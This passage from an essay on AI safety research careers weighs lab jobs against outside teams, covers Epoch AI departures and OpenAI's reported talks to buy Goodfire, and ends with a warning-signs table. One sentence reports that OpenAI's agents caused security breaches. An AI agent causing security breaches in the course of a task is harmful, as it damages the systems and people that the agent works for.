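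People who start on an outside team and later move to a lab can wait to see which lab is ahead or most needs their help, while an employee of a lab that has fallen behind may find it harder to switch. But outsiders may wait too long. They have to notice that it is time to move, leave their organisation in good order and then learn how the lab works. Each member of a team may also stay because the others are staying, even if they would all do more good at a lab. A team can reduce this problem by agreeing on a date, or an event such as a rival tool making theirs obsolete, when everyone will reconsider.

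Switching can also erode other people's trust. When three employees of Epoch AI left for a commercial venture, Leong, in *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, called it a "massive burning of the commons". In Leong's view, people share information freely with forecasting and evaluation groups because they don't expect the staff to use it to speed up AI. The complaint seems fair if the three used information shared in confidence, but too strict if it means nobody may ever change their mind about AI. A team can avoid some of the bitterness by telling its sources and donors early what departing staff may take with them.

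A sale to a lab is much harder to reverse than a job there. The interpretability company Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in its February 2026 funding round, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its agents had caused security breaches.

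It isn't clear that OpenAI made Goodfire a formal $5 billion offer, although people often describe Goodfire as having rejected one. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an account of the report by the Chinese news site IT之家, says that a senior OpenAI manager proposed either buying Goodfire for over $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The two companies agreed on embedded work instead.

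This commercial argument doesn't show that independent safety research is more useful, but it resembles the calculation for the training method, because a tool that could help four labs loses much of its value if only one can use it. Anthropic and Google would probably be reluctant to let a company owned by OpenAI look inside their models. Goodfire can also still sell itself later, perhaps for less, whereas a buyer would be unlikely to let it become independent again. But Goodfire lacks the independence an evaluator should have, since it sells to labs and, as IT之家 notes, Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

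A lab can't buy shares in a charity, but it can get much of the same benefit by hiring the charity's senior staff. Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher, Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Before a lab approaches their staff, founders should decide who would maintain their tests and what would happen to other labs' confidential material. A public licence for the tests and a promise to delete the confidential material would cover most of this.

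### Warning signs

Any of these can happen once through bad luck. If one happens again within a few months, the researcher should make a change, ideally one chosen in advance.

| Route | Warning sign | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Managers keep moving the project's staff or computing power to product work | Cut the project down to what the remaining staff can finish, or ask to continue it elsewhere |
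| Lab employee | The team's findings lead to meetings but never to a change in a model or a release | Move to the team that owns the decision, or leave |
| Lab employee | The researcher can no longer name a result that would make them oppose a release | Discuss the lab's plans with a well-informed critic, within the confidentiality rules |
| Outside team using public access | Two new models have come out and nobody has used the test | Ask the intended users what result would change a decision, then redesign the test or stop |
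| Outside team using public access | People at several labs say they have already tried the idea | Ask for a short contract at one of them before spending more |
| Outside team working with a lab | The team softens its drafts before the lab has asked for any changes | Give the final edit to someone who doesn't need the lab's goodwill |
| Outside team working with a lab | One lab supplies most of the team's income, computing power or data | Find another supplier before starting the next project |
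| Company selling safety tools | Its biggest customers are the labs whose safety it publicly judges | Keep selling the tools and leave the judging to someone else |
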